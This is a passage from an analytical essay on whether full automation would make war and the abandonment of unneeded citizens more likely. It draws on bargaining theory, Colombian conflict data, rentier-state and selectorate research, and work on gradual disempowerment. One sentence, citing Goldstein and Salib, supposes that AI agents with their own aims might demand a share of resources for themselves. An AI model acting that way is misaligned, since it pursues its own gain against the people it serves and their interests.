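A simpler example, which leaves out much of the model, shows how close the choice between seizing and trading can be. Two equal groups can each produce one unit of goods in each of two periods, and the two periods count equally. At peace, each group uses 20 per cent of its output for arms and has 0.8 units left per period, or 1.6 in total. Trade multiplies the value of these goods by a factor that depends on how distinct the two groups' goods are. By the formula in the previous section, the factor is 1.19 when *s* is 5 and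 1.04 when *s* is 20.

If the two groups fight in the first period, they have 1.6 units left between them after arming. War destroys 10 per cent of this and leaves 1.44. Each group has an even chance of winning it, so each gets 0.72 on average. In the second period the winner disarms and keeps all 2 units, so each group gets 1 on average. War is therefore worth 1.72 to each group, and peace is better if the trade factor is above about 1.08.

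| How distinct the goods are | Share of first-period goods that war destroys | Value of peace | Value of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 5 (trade factor 1.19) | 10% | 1.90 | 1.72 |
| *s* = 20 (trade factor 1.04) | 10% | 1.66 | 1.72 |
| *s* = 20 (trade factor 1.04) | 30% | 1.66 | 1.56 |

Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the result. If the damage lasts into the second period, as it does in Garfinkel and Syropoulos's model, a war that destroys 10 per cent is worth only 1.62, and peace is better even when *s* is 20. A longer future favours war. Over six periods instead of two, war is worth 5.72 and peace 5.71, even with the higher trade factor. Peace is better over any length of time only if the trade factor is at least 1.25, because a group that has fought can expect one unit in each later period, while an armed peace gives it 0.8 times the factor.

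The example also assumes that the winner cannot make the loser's goods. Similarly, in Garfinkel and Syropoulos's model, a conqueror captures the other country's resource but not the knowledge of how that country used it. That is reasonable when the knowledge is in the heads of people who may flee or refuse to help. Under full automation, much of it would be in software and machines, which a conqueror might capture or copy. It could then have both kinds of goods without trading. The trade factor would multiply both the value of war (1.72) and the value of peace (1.6), so war would pay better. If war destroyed 30 per cent, peace would pay better, but because of the destruction rather than the gains from trade.

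Garfinkel and Syropoulos briefly discuss a version in which the winner, like a colonial power, forces the losing side to keep producing its own goods. They expect the cost of organising production and punishing rebels to make war less attractive in many cases. A conqueror with automated factories would not need the losers to produce anything, though it might still have to protect those factories from sabotage.

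### Why two sides that know the odds might still fight

People usually expect rivals to bargain because war destroys part of what they want. In an example from *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, Strongland has an 80 per cent chance of beating Weakville, and both would do better dividing what is at stake roughly four to one than fighting over it.

Even when two groups want the same holy city and neither will share it, Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that there are agreements both would prefer to fighting. For instance, they could draw lots for the city, with odds that match each side's chance of winning a war. But the group that lost the draw would have no reason to hand the city over. So the obstacle is a commitment problem rather than the difference in values, and groups with identical values could have it too.

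Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why rational leaders fail to reach a bargain. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that it has reason to hide or exaggerate. In 1904 the Japanese chief of staff thought his country had an even chance of beating Russia if it attacked at once, while Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. Japan could have explained why its chances were better than Russia believed, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe the explanation, and revealing its war plan would have made the plan less likely to work. Groups with automated armies that had never fought could easily misjudge each other in the same way. A group could hardly prove how good its military software was without helping its rivals to defeat it.

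The other reason is that neither side can trust the other to keep the bargain. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can safely trust the other's promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings do not help, because the victim of a broken promise would be dead and unable to retaliate.

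Two groups may be unable to find a peaceful division of resources if attacking first improves the odds of winning enough. Suppose group A would win 70 per cent of the time if it attacked first and 40 per cent of the time if B did, and each group would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the resources at stake by fighting. A will refrain from attacking only if it gets at least 60 per cent of the total, and B only if A gets no more than 50 per cent, so no division satisfies both. If each would lose a fifth by fighting, any share for A between 50 and 60 per cent would give neither a reason to attack.

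Fearon doubts that leaders often believe attacking is best whatever the other side does, but he thinks an advantage to striking first has probably made some wars more likely. He adds that better offensive weapons can instead make leaders more cautious, if they make both total victory and total defeat more likely without favouring whoever strikes first.

Commitment problems also arise when power shifts quickly. Suppose two groups have 100 units a year to divide for two years. A war would destroy 10 units a year from then on, and the winner would take the rest. A has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war this year, but B is growing, and by next year A's chance will have fallen to 20 per cent. If A fights now, it can expect 70 per cent of 180 units, or 126. If it waits, B will have no reason to give it more next year than it could expect from fighting, which is 20 per cent of 90, or 18. Even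 if B handed over all 100 units this year, A would end up with only 118. B may promise to give more later, but it can break the promise once it is stronger. If A's chance fell only to 40 per cent, it could get up to 136 by waiting, and the two could reach a deal.

Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power also explain wars that begin because attacking first brings an advantage, and disputes over things that make their owner stronger. One such thing is the Golan Heights, a plateau that Israel captured from Syria in 1967. Under full automation, almost everything worth owning would strengthen its owner in a somewhat similar way. A group that gave up a power station would also give up the machines the station could run, some of which might be weapons. A concession made to keep the peace could therefore leave the group less able to resist the next demand.

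AI could also make power shift much faster. Suppose two groups have automated economies of equal size, and one doubles every year while the other doubles every two years. After four years, the first would be four times the size of the second. If both groups spent the same share on arms, Garfinkel and Syropoulos's formula implies that the first group's chance of winning would rise from 50 to 80 per cent. At growth rates of 3 and 1 per cent, more typical of today's economies, the same shift would take about 70 years. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to a race for AI far more capable than people, and finds a significant risk that a state would attack before its rival developed it.

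But fast growth also makes conquest less attractive as a way of getting rich. A group that doubles in size every year would gain as much by waiting a year as by capturing the resources of an equal rival, and losing a year of growth to war would cancel the gain from conquest. This reason for restraint lasts only while there are unclaimed resources to grow into. The fear of falling behind would be strongest while growth was fast. A group that got through that danger could still face another once growth slowed, when the desire for a neighbour's land would be strongest.

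### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Evidence from Colombia's civil war supports the idea that people fight less when income comes from work and more when it comes from something they can steal. *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Dube and Vargas, 2008) examines violence in about 900 municipalities between 1988 and 2005. Left-wing guerrillas, right-wing paramilitaries and the government were all fighting, and the guerrillas and paramilitaries recruited mainly among rural workers.

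Growing coffee takes a lot of labour, while producing oil mostly takes capital. World markets set both prices, so the researchers could see what happened when a price changed for reasons unrelated to local violence.

| Price change | Extra violence, compared with areas that did not produce the commodity |
|---|---|
| Coffee down 68%, 1997–2003 | In the average coffee municipality: 4% more guerrilla attacks, 7% more paramilitary attacks, 8% more clashes, 6% more casualties |
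| Oil up 137%, 1998–2005 | 13% more paramilitary attacks in the average oil-producing municipality, and 27% more in the average one that transported oil |

(These figures come from a draft of the article, which appeared in 2013.) When coffee became cheaper, wages in coffee areas fell, which made it easier for armed groups to recruit. When oil became more expensive, local governments in oil areas collected more revenue, and armed groups had more to steal. Dube and Vargas found the same pattern for other goods. Higher prices for sugar, bananas, palm and tobacco went with less violence, and higher prices for coal and gold went with more. They also checked whether coffee farmers had switched to coca, the source of cocaine, and found that this did not explain the results.

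Under full automation, people without wages would have little to lose by joining an armed group, but the group might not want them if robots fought better. Falling wages might then add less to violence than they did in Colombia. The incentive to seize assets would remain, because nearly all income would come from assets more like oil wells than coffee farms. But Colombia already had several armies and a state that could not control them, whereas Norway has a lot of oil and no paramilitaries. Even in Colombia, the changes in violence were modest given how far prices had moved.

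Armed groups in Colombia drilled so many holes in the main oil pipeline that people nicknamed it "the flute". But they did not always need to capture the oil. In one case, the mayors of six oil towns gave a paramilitary group control of more than half of their budgets. A group could similarly take over an automated economy by controlling the officials who collect its taxes or rents, without damaging any machines.

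Trade with outsiders can make such disputes worse. Garfinkel, Skaperdas and Syropoulos consider a country where two groups dispute land containing oil. If the oil sells for more abroad than at home, opening the country to trade makes the land more valuable, and both groups arm more heavily. If foreign oil is cheaper, trade has the opposite effect. In their earlier paper, *International Trade and Transnational Insecurity* (2009), the extra cost of arming can cancel the whole gain from trade. They mention the dispute over the Nile, where Egypt threatened to bomb Ethiopia's planned dams. Cotton needs a lot of water, so a higher world price for Egyptian cotton makes the river more worth fighting over. If automated economies everywhere wanted the same minerals or sunny land, groups with rival claims to them could have more reason to fight, even if they sold to a peaceful world market.

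### Has conquest paid?

Conquerors of industrial countries have sometimes profited. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), Peter Liberman studied occupations including German rule in Western Europe during the Second World War, Japanese rule in Korea, Taiwan and Manchuria, and Soviet rule in Eastern Europe. He found that a ruthless occupier could extract a great deal. Industrial societies had more to take, most people kept working because they needed to eat, and modern policing and communications made resistance easier to suppress.

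Stephen Brooks replied in "The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest" (1999) that economic changes since then had made conquest less rewarding, at least in advanced economies. Companies now spread production across many countries, so a conqueror may capture a factory that is useless without parts from elsewhere. Advanced industries also depend on skilled people, who are hard to coerce into innovating, and on foreign investors, who avoid occupied countries.

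Brooks's point about skilled people would no longer apply under full automation, because a conqueror would not need them. His point about supply chains would still apply while groups depended on each other for parts, but it would matter less to a group whose machines could make everything. So full automation could weaken most of the economic obstacles to conquest that have grown since 1945, and Liberman's occupiers profited even without it.

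Wars have also been very expensive. Garfinkel, Skaperdas and Syropoulos cite an estimate by Stiglitz and Bilmes (2012) that the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq had cost the United States between 4 and 6 trillion dollars, or roughly 25 to 40 per cent of a year's GDP. The United States was not trying to annex either country, so the estimate is better evidence of what fighting and occupation cost than of whether plunder pays. Robots might make fighting and occupation cheaper. Garfinkel and colleagues also cite an estimate by Blomberg and Hess (2012) that conflict reduced countries' consumption by 9 per cent on average between 1954 and 2005, and by more than half in Iraq and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

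Armstrong offers further reasons why states rarely invade each other. Governments seldom consider what their country could gain over millions of years, they dislike risk, and they would have trouble persuading their elites and the public to support a war of plunder. He thinks the United States could hardly invade Britain even if it stood to gain. These reasons don't depend on Britain's workers being useful. But public opinion restrains a government only if the government needs the public's support, or at least its soldiers' obedience.

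### Making conquest cost more than it is worth

Other countries can make conquest unprofitable by uniting against the conqueror. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and took control of its oilfields, which were valuable whoever owned them. The United Nations imposed a trade embargo within a week, and a coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out by the end of February 1991. Coalition members had their own reasons to act, as several feared for their oil supplies and Saudi Arabia feared it would be invaded next.

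Garfinkel and Syropoulos reach a similar conclusion when they add a neutral third country to their model. Peace between the other two is more stable if the third country stops trading with whichever one starts a war. If it keeps trading with the aggressor, the countries lose less by going to war. Such sanctions would have less effect on a group whose machines could supply nearly everything it needed. Military coalitions might still work, but only if the groups willing to fight were together stronger than the aggressor. Even a small lead could be enough to defeat a coalition if AI let the leader grow much faster than the other groups before they had agreed on what to do.

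Owners can also threaten to destroy what an invader wants. Data centres are large, stay in one place, and depend on power lines and cooling equipment that a few missiles could destroy. Their owners could also erase the AI models they run. In "Broken Nest" (2021), Jared McKinney and Peter Harris argued that Taiwan should similarly threaten to destroy its own chip factories if China invaded. The threat works less well for natural resources, which are harder to destroy. Iraqi soldiers set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells as they retreated, but crews had put out the last fires by November 1991, and most of the oil was still in the ground. A group that wanted its neighbour's sunlight and copper could still gain by invading, even if the neighbour destroyed its own computers.

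Fragile data centres could also encourage an attack. If two groups could each disable the other's AI with a single strike, each would have an advantage in striking first, like Fearon's gunslingers. Fragile data centres would therefore make peace safer only if a group that had lost its own could still retaliate. Groups could preserve that ability by spreading their computers among many sites or by keeping weapons that work without them.

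Nuclear weapons already let some states retaliate without a large economy or many soldiers. Suppose a group with 100 units of resources considers seizing 5 from a neighbour whose missiles could destroy half of what the attacker owns. Even if the group were otherwise certain to win, the attack would be worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation was below 10 per cent. In the terms of Garfinkel and Syropoulos's model, nuclear war is so destructive that peace would be stable even without trade, as long as both sides could still strike back after an attack.

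Better AI might weaken that guarantee by finding submarines or intercepting missiles, but nobody knows by how much. Nuclear threats are also hard to believe when the stakes are small, so they may not stop a neighbour from taking one solar farm at a time. Only nine states have nuclear weapons. Other states, and every religious community, company and minority, would need other means of defence or a protector willing to run the risk for them.

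## Would governments still protect people whose work they do not need?

A religious minority or a poor town cannot deter an invader by itself. It relies on its state to do that and to protect it from its neighbours. Under full automation, whether groups with different values could keep living in one country therefore depends largely on whether the state would still have reasons to protect people who produced nothing.

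Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments would lose many of their reasons to protect such people. People influence their governments by voting, protesting and going to court. They also have influence because a government needs their work and taxes, and needs some of them to serve as soldiers, police officers and clerks. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate this second kind of influence because nobody has ever seen a state without it. A state that got its revenue from machines' work and used machines as its officials and soldiers might keep its elections and courts but gradually stop acting in its citizens' interests, even if nobody planned it.

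Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, argues in an interview with 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated people well for the past 200 or 300 years because the states needed them, and because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth. One of his examples, taken from the political scientist Allan Dafoe, is Prussia in the 1700s. Armies with muskets were beating knights and badly armed peasants, and musketeers needed some education, so Prussia began to school its people. The elite resisted, but could not let Prussia fall behind its rivals. If this account is right, competition might later force states to stop investing in people whose work they no longer need.

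This history explains schools better than it explains rights. Prussia taught its people to read long before it let them vote. When it did let them vote, it gave most of the influence to those who paid the most tax, even though it needed the work of all the voters. From 1849 it divided voters into three classes, each of which paid a third of the direct taxes and chose a third of the electors. At first the top class contained about 5 per cent of voters and the bottom class more than 80 per cent.

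Being needed has not reliably kept people alive either. The Khmer Rouge killed or starved roughly a fifth of Cambodians in under four years, while running an economy that consisted almost entirely of farm labour. Duvenaud names Cambodia as perhaps the extreme case, but says that even the worst governments have killed no more than a small fraction of their people, which understates deaths on this scale. Still, people could be in more danger when a state does not need their work, even if they are not safe when it does.

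### Taxes, oil and the owners of AI

A state that lives on taxes has to keep its taxpayers productive and reasonably willing to pay. A rentier state lives on income from a resource, typically sold abroad, rather than on taxing its people's work. According to MERIP's *Libya's Revolution Revisited* (1986), taxation requires at least a grudging agreement about how much people should pay, and a rentier state can avoid reaching one.

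The Egyptian economist Hazem Beblawi wrote in *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (1987) that oil provided more than 90 per cent of government revenue in the Arab oil states of the 1980s but employed no more than 2 or 3 per cent of their workers. Citizens paid almost no tax and were much less demanding about political participation. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar if governments come to depend on taxes from AI profits. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, makes the same comparison and urges governments to pass such taxes before they lose their reasons to do so.

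Goldstein and Salib object that this misreads Beblawi, who says a rentier economy depends on income from abroad and that even a large domestic rent is not enough. They are right about what he says, but his reason would not hold under full automation. He thinks a domestic rent cannot last without a vigorous domestic productive sector. A landlord's rent, for example, comes out of what his tenants earn, so a state that taxes landlords still needs the tenants to work. If machines did all the producing, the productive sector could be vigorous without employing anyone, and a state could live on it without needing its people.

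Another difference, according to Goldstein and Salib, is that Gulf governments own their oil, whereas citizens would own the AI. The state would need those citizens to pay taxes. If they refused, or threatened to shut down their machines, it would lose revenue, as it does today when workers go on strike.

But that would give influence to the people who owned AI, as Prussia's voting system gave it to the people who paid tax. Most citizens would have some of this influence if ownership were widespread, but none if a few families owned nearly everything. Beblawi expected the few who control a large rent to use it to seize political power, unless the political elite took the rent first.

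A government could also defeat a refusal by AI owners more easily than a strike. If it arrests striking engineers, it still has to find someone to do the engineering, but if it seizes a data centre, it can run the machines itself. Goldstein and Salib come close to conceding this elsewhere when they argue that a democracy could easily expropriate a private company that owned all the AI and share out the proceeds. But if the state can easily take the machines, it does not depend on the owner's cooperation. After taking them, it would own the source of its income, as the Gulf governments do, and the public would have to rely on elections to control it.

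### What oil has done to governments

The Gulf states show that a government may provide generously for people whose work it does not need. Beblawi describes free or very cheap health care and education, often of good quality, and government jobs for most citizens who want one. In Kuwait in the early 1950s, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim bought land from notable families at prices that had little to do with its value, to give them a stake in the new state. *Position* is wrong to claim that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. People in the Gulf have received a share of the oil money, but mostly as a favour from their rulers. Duvenaud says Saudis with comfortable make-work jobs are likely to lose them if they cause trouble for the crown prince.

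The Gulf also fits poorly with Duvenaud's argument, because the people who do most of the work there have the fewest rights. Foreigners make up nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and both economies would stop without them. Beblawi describes how a foreigner who wanted to practise a trade in the Gulf needed a citizen as a sponsor and paid the sponsor a share of the proceeds. Entitlement to good treatment there depends on citizenship, which people normally inherit. A group without work might therefore do well if its members were already citizens, but badly if the state could redefine who counted as one.

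Norway is the hopeful case because it has a lot of oil and remains a democracy. Autor and Kausik note that it invests its oil profits in a national fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens. But Norway was a democracy with strong institutions long before it found oil. Most of its government's revenue still comes from the rest of the economy, so its politicians have always needed Norwegians' work.

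Many studies have found that countries with more oil tend to be less democratic. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011; earlier version 2009), Haber and Menaldo doubted that oil was the cause. They explained that comparisons between countries can mislead because countries differ in lasting ways that researchers have not measured. A long history of weak government, for instance, might keep a country undemocratic and also make it depend on oil by holding back industry. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed the same countries over long periods, with some data going back to 1800. They found no sign that growing dependence on resources undermined democracy or kept dictatorships in place.

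Andersen and Ross re-examined that analysis in *The Big Oil Change* (2012). In the version published in 2014, they accepted that it might be right about the years before the 1970s, but found that oil had made transitions to democracy less likely since about 1980. They attributed the change to the nationalisations of the 1970s, after which governments kept profits that had previously gone to foreign companies. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), Ross reviewed the research and also found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer.

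If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who receives the rent. That supports Goldstein and Salib's emphasis on private ownership, but it makes expropriating the AI companies look more dangerous than they suggest. The evidence that oil keeps dictators in power is stronger than the evidence that it destroys democracies. Venezuela had elected governments for four decades while relying largely on oil revenue, although it later became a dictatorship. This is somewhat reassuring for people in today's democracies, but every ruler in these studies still needed people to serve as soldiers.

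### Why the rich might share, and when they would stop

People can also make a government listen by threatening to overthrow it. A rich elite that faces a revolt has a commitment problem, because the poor do not trust it to keep sharing its wealth once the danger passes. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, which Goldstein and Salib draw on, democracy is a way to solve that problem.

Suppose a country produces 100 units of income a year, all of which go to the elite, and both sides look ten years ahead. The army is weak this year, so the poor would certainly win a revolt, but they won't get another chance. The damage from a revolt would cut the country's income to 30 units a year, so revolting is worth 300 to the poor over the ten years. The elite can hand over at most 100 this year. The elite could instead promise 40 a year, which would be worth 400 to the poor and leave the elite with 600,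 but from next year the elite would have no reason to pay. So the poor revolt, and both sides end up worse off than under the deal.

The elite can avoid this by giving the poor the vote. The majority can then set taxes every year and collect the 40 units itself. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, the promise is credible because taking the vote away again is hard, requiring either broad consent or a coup.

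Now suppose the state has better surveillance and robot soldiers, so that a revolt would have only a 20 per cent chance of success. A revolt would then be worth 60 units to the poor, and the elite could prevent it with a single payment of a little over 60 this year, without giving anyone the vote. If a revolt had no chance, the elite would not need to pay. The elite could therefore lose its reason to grant democracy well before revolt became impossible.

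Goldstein and Salib accept that if the risk of revolution fell to zero, elites would have no special reason to share. They think it is hard to say whether it will. AI could help a state detect plots, but new technology might also make powerful weapons cheap enough for ordinary citizens, which would give leaders more to fear. They add that AI agents with their own aims might demand a share, though that would not help people if the agents wanted it for themselves.

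Cheap weapons seem less likely than the threat of a mass revolt to make governments treat people well. If any ten people could release a plague, a government could not make itself safe by treating the majority well, because at least ten people would always be angry. It would have a strong reason to watch everyone. Duvenaud also doubts that governments would let citizens use AI that could organise an effective uprising. He expects officials to have AI that does whatever they ask, and everyone else to have a more limited version.

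Protest could become easier to suppress too. In early 2022, Canadian truckers who objected to a vaccine rule parked their trucks in the streets around parliament in Ottawa and blocked them for about three weeks, until the police cleared them. Duvenaud points out that if trucks drive themselves, protesters will not have trucks to block streets with.

### What happens when officials refuse

Rulers need other people to enforce their orders. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which this protects the public. If a government badly mistreats the families its soldiers come from, the soldiers may overthrow it or fail to defend it against others who try to. Individual soldiers and officials can also refuse particular orders.

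Both kinds of protection worked in Germany in March 1920, when right-wing troops marched into Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. The army's commanders would not fight the rebels, and the elected government fled. But civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and a general strike stopped trains and cut off gas, water and electricity in the capital. Kapp gave up after four days. If machines had run the ministries and power stations, and had obeyed whoever held the government buildings, he might have stayed in power.

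Human soldiers are not a dependable safeguard, though. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government sent the troops in under other officers, and the army killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. A state needs only enough soldiers who will obey, and it can often find them by recruiting from another region or religion. Minorities with few members in the army have never had much of this protection.

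Governments would still have legitimate reasons to automate. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI officials to be cheaper, more consistent and less corrupt than human ones. Crime might fall and public services improve. Rulers would also see an advantage in officials who would not build their own power bases or defy orders on grounds of conscience. A country that relied on human soldiers could also lose a war to one that did not.

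### How many supporters does a leader need?

Goldstein and Salib draw on selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set out in 2003, to describe what a government loses when it no longer needs many people. The theory assumes that leaders want to stay in power and that each needs the support of a group called the winning coalition to do so. This group is just over half of the voters in a democracy, but it may be a few generals in a dictatorship.

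Suppose a leader has a budget of 100. The leader could spend it on one public good, such as clean water, that is worth 1 to each person in the country, or divide it among the members of the winning coalition.

| Supporters the leader needs | Value to each if the leader pays them | Value to each of the public good | What keeps their support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | Payments |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | Either |
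| 600 | 0.17 | 1 | The public good |

A leader who needs 600 supporters cannot afford to bribe them all, so he provides clean water instead, even if he cares about nobody. People whose support he does not need get the water too. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why AI would change this, since leaders would still have to win over enough voters to stay in office.

However, under full automation most people would need an income from the state, and an income is not a public good, because a leader can pay it to some people and not to others. Suppose the country has 1,199 voters and the government has 1,200 left after providing clean water. Equal payments would give everyone about 1. A majority of 600 could instead vote to take 2 each and leave the other 599 with nothing. Today this would hurt the majority, because it relies on the minority's work and taxes. Under full automation the majority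 would lose nothing, so a democracy could have a large winning coalition and still abandon a large minority.

Pensioners are an encouraging precedent. In most rich democracies the state does not need their work, but they vote in large numbers and governments protect their pensions. Young voters also have a reason to support those pensions, because they expect to be old one day. Members of a religious majority have less reason to vote for a minority's income, because few of them expect to join that minority.

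### Competing for a share

Duvenaud predicts that citizens who live on state payments would become something like full-time activists. People who earn their living can usually get richer without making others poorer, but if everyone lives on a share of a fixed budget, a group can get ahead only by persuading the government to give it more, which leaves less for everyone else. He thinks this would also erode toleration. A government that decides who gets what has to form some opinion about which ways of life deserve support, so each group would have a reason to argue that its neighbours' way of life deserves less.

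Majority voting would do little to settle such a contest. Suppose three religious communities with equal numbers of votes have 90 units to divide. The first two could agree to take 45 each and leave the third with nothing. The third could then offer the second 50 units and keep 40. The first, now left out, could offer the third 50. Whatever the division, some pair could gain by making a new deal, so each community has to keep campaigning in case the next deal excludes it.

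Large families would make it harder to protect people whose work is not needed. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud for 80,000 Hours, points out that if the state pays every person an income, people who have many children impose a cost on everyone else. A religious community that encouraged large families would receive a growing share of the money and eventually of the votes. Its neighbours might call for limits on births, which the community could see as an attack on its faith. Duvenaud agrees that unlimited population growth would be unstable in the long run.

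He also acknowledges that the contest need not be purely zero-sum. The budget might grow very fast, though not because of anything its recipients did, and people could campaign together for a larger payment to everyone. An equal payment fixed by a hard-to-amend constitution would also leave less to compete for.

Evidence from the Gulf supports part of Duvenaud's prediction. Beblawi writes that interest groups there organised to get a large share of the state's income, and that citizenship became a financial asset. When Kuwait reserved shares in new companies for its citizens, some citizens sold their right to buy the shares. Members of Kuwait's elected parliament later repeatedly pressed the government to pay off citizens' personal debts. But most Gulf citizens are not full-time activists, and Beblawi thought that living without taxes made people less interested in politics. The prediction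 probably fits democracies better than monarchies, because citizens who can vote have more to gain from campaigning.

Duvenaud expects governments to respond by restricting political freedom. He thinks a state can tolerate protest today because most people have jobs to go to, but that it could not function if 30 or 40 per cent of the population had nothing to do but protest. Wiblin notices a tension, since people seem to be losing political power while gaining the time and AI help to use it. Duvenaud answers that governments would crack down precisely because people had become such effective campaigners. That is possible, but a government that still had to win elections would take a large risk by cracking down on so many voters.

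### Do votes count if machines carry out the orders?

Much of Goldstein and Salib's case therefore rests on elections. They argue that voters do not want to starve, and that democracies have responded to such pressure with taxes and redistribution. If AI displaced most workers, nearly everyone would demand redistribution. It would also leave ordinary people as the main customers of the automated economy, which would therefore keep producing what they wanted. *How to Count AIs* (2026) also relies on elections, stating that humans will keep the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI.

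Kulveit and colleagues do not dispute that the state could feed people. They argue that redistribution makes people more dependent on the state just as it needs them less. A voter whose whole income comes from the government may hesitate to oppose it. Elections could also continue but matter less if politicians relied on AI to choose and write laws, and those laws became too complicated for people to understand.

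Votes also have force only because others act on them. When a president loses an election and refuses to leave, soldiers and officials have to decide whom to obey. In the example above, if ten people control the automated police and army, a leader who has lost the support of the 600 voters can pay those ten people 10 each and ignore the result. The winning coalition then shrinks from 600 to 10 without any change to the constitution.

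The same change would undermine Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the vote as a credible promise. The promise is credible because revoking the vote takes a coup, and coups are difficult largely because many people have to go along with them. Duvenaud says that today, if someone announced on the radio that he was the new president, others could call soldiers they knew to find out whether it was true. With a robot army, a few people with administrator access might be able to take over without persuading anyone else. In their replies, Goldstein and Salib mostly assume that this has not happened. They do not explain how voters would enforce an election result against a government that no longer needed human soldiers, unless the machines themselves would refuse to help overturn it.

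Wiblin doubts that Britain would turn autocratic as soon as AI replaced its workers, because most British people, including those in government, do not want to live in a dictatorship. Duvenaud agrees that the change would be slow at first. He expects people's connection to the state to weaken gradually, perhaps until machines do much of the army's work, followed by a faster seizure of power. Even if a coup is unlikely in any particular year, machines that could carry one out might remain in service for generations, and only one government would have to be willing to use them.

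Rivalry between states could also lead governments to spend less on citizens who produce nothing, because that money could go to weapons instead. At Duvenaud's 2025 workshop, one speaker argued that such competition limits how much states can spend on welfare. Another participant replied with a model in which two rival powers could both keep spending heavily on it. Wiblin doubts that the rivalry would be fierce enough to force a government to take away its people's freedom. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises stories of gradual disempowerment more generally, noting that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Under full automation, that progress has already happened, but it is uncertain how hard states would then have to compete.

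Countries could make a coup harder by dividing control of their automated forces among many people from rival parties, so that no ten of them could carry one out. They could also keep human police. This would do little to weaken them in a war, because police officers do not have to defeat a foreign army. But human police could not stop their own country's robot army if a few people controlled it.

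## Do differences in values matter more or less when resources are abundant?

If a few people control the machines that guard everyone else, much depends on what they want and how much they need to get it. The hopeful view is that full automation would make even intolerant groups easier to live with by making them rich. A movement with a thousand times the land and energy it can use could leave its neighbours alone while giving up almost nothing. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect the people who make society's decisions after AGI to be millions or even billions of times richer than people are today. Whether that would make them accommodating depends on how much a group still wants more resources when it already has plenty.

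### Splitting 100 units or gambling for all of them

Suppose two groups can either split 100 units of resources evenly or fight for all of them. Each group is equally likely to win, and fighting destroys nothing.

A group's values have diminishing returns if each further unit of resources adds less value than the last. Suppose there are 100 units in total, and the value a group gets is the square root of the number it holds. Half of the units are worth √50, or about 7.1. All 100 are worth 10, so an even chance of winning them in a conflict is worth 5, and the group prefers to split them peacefully.

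A group has linear values if each further unit of resources counts as much as the last, as for a movement that wants to build as many temples as possible and values every temple equally. Such a group values half of the resources the same as an even chance of winning them all, so a small military edge can make it prefer to fight. With a 55 per cent chance of winning, it would rather fight than accept half, while the square-root group would need a chance of about 71 per cent.

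The stronger group could also demand a bigger share instead of fighting, and diminishing returns make it easier to agree on one. Suppose each group believes it has a 60 per cent chance of winning. Two linear groups would each refuse anything less than 60 units, so they couldn't agree on how to split the 100 available. Two square-root groups would each accept as little as 36, so they could misjudge each other's strength quite badly and still reach a deal. Fearon considers such misjudgement a main cause of war.

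### Does getting richer help?

Having 10,000 units to divide instead of 100 would not change either group's choice. The square-root group would still fight only if it had at least a 71 per cent chance of winning, and the linear group only if it had more than a 50 per cent chance. Wealth changes the choice for groups whose values follow other curves. The table shows how likely victory has to be before a group would rather fight than accept half.

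| What the group values | 100 units to divide | 10,000 units to divide |
|---|---|---|
| Values that level off | 92% | 99.9% |
| Square root | 71% | 71% |
| Comfort first, then a cause | 71% | 50.5% |
| Linear | 50% | 50% |

In the first row, a group with x units gets a value of x/(x + 10), which never rises above 1. The hopeful view is right about groups like this, because once they are rich, they could gain almost nothing from a war and could lose everything they have.

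The group in the third row spends on its members' comfort and on a cause. Comfort is worth 20 times the square root of the units spent on it, and the cause is worth 1 per unit. The group does best by spending its first 100 units on comfort and the rest on the cause. When there is little to divide, it spends only on comfort and is cautious about gambling. But when there is a lot, nearly everything it could win would go to the cause, so it is almost as willing to gamble as a linear group.

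MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that as people become very rich, they will shift their spending towards whichever of their wants diminish most slowly. Those wants may or may not be generous. Someone might want to own galaxies as collector's items, or might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000. Others might want larger works of art than their rivals have, which two rivals can't both achieve, however rich they are.

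Today's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn roughly $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They give about $50 billion a year to philanthropy, or 6 per cent of that income. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat this as weak evidence against the idea that riches make people give most of their money away. That seems fair, since no billionaire is anywhere near as rich as the people they have in mind.

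### Trading over right and wrong

Groups with different values can sometimes do better by trading than by just dividing resources between them. In "Moral Trade" (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord gave that name to exchanges in which each side does something the other cares about morally, so that both consider the result better. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter. Bob agrees to start recycling if Annie stops dropping litter. Each makes a small sacrifice for what they see as a large improvement.

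Bob could agree to recycle if Annie stops littering, and neither of them would need a job to make this trade. Even someone with no property could offer to change how they live, though a person who can afford very little also has little to give up. Each side has to believe that the other would not have changed anyway. If Annie was already about to stop littering, Bob's recycling didn't change what she did. And if people learn that Bob will recycle in exchange for litterers stopping, some may start littering.

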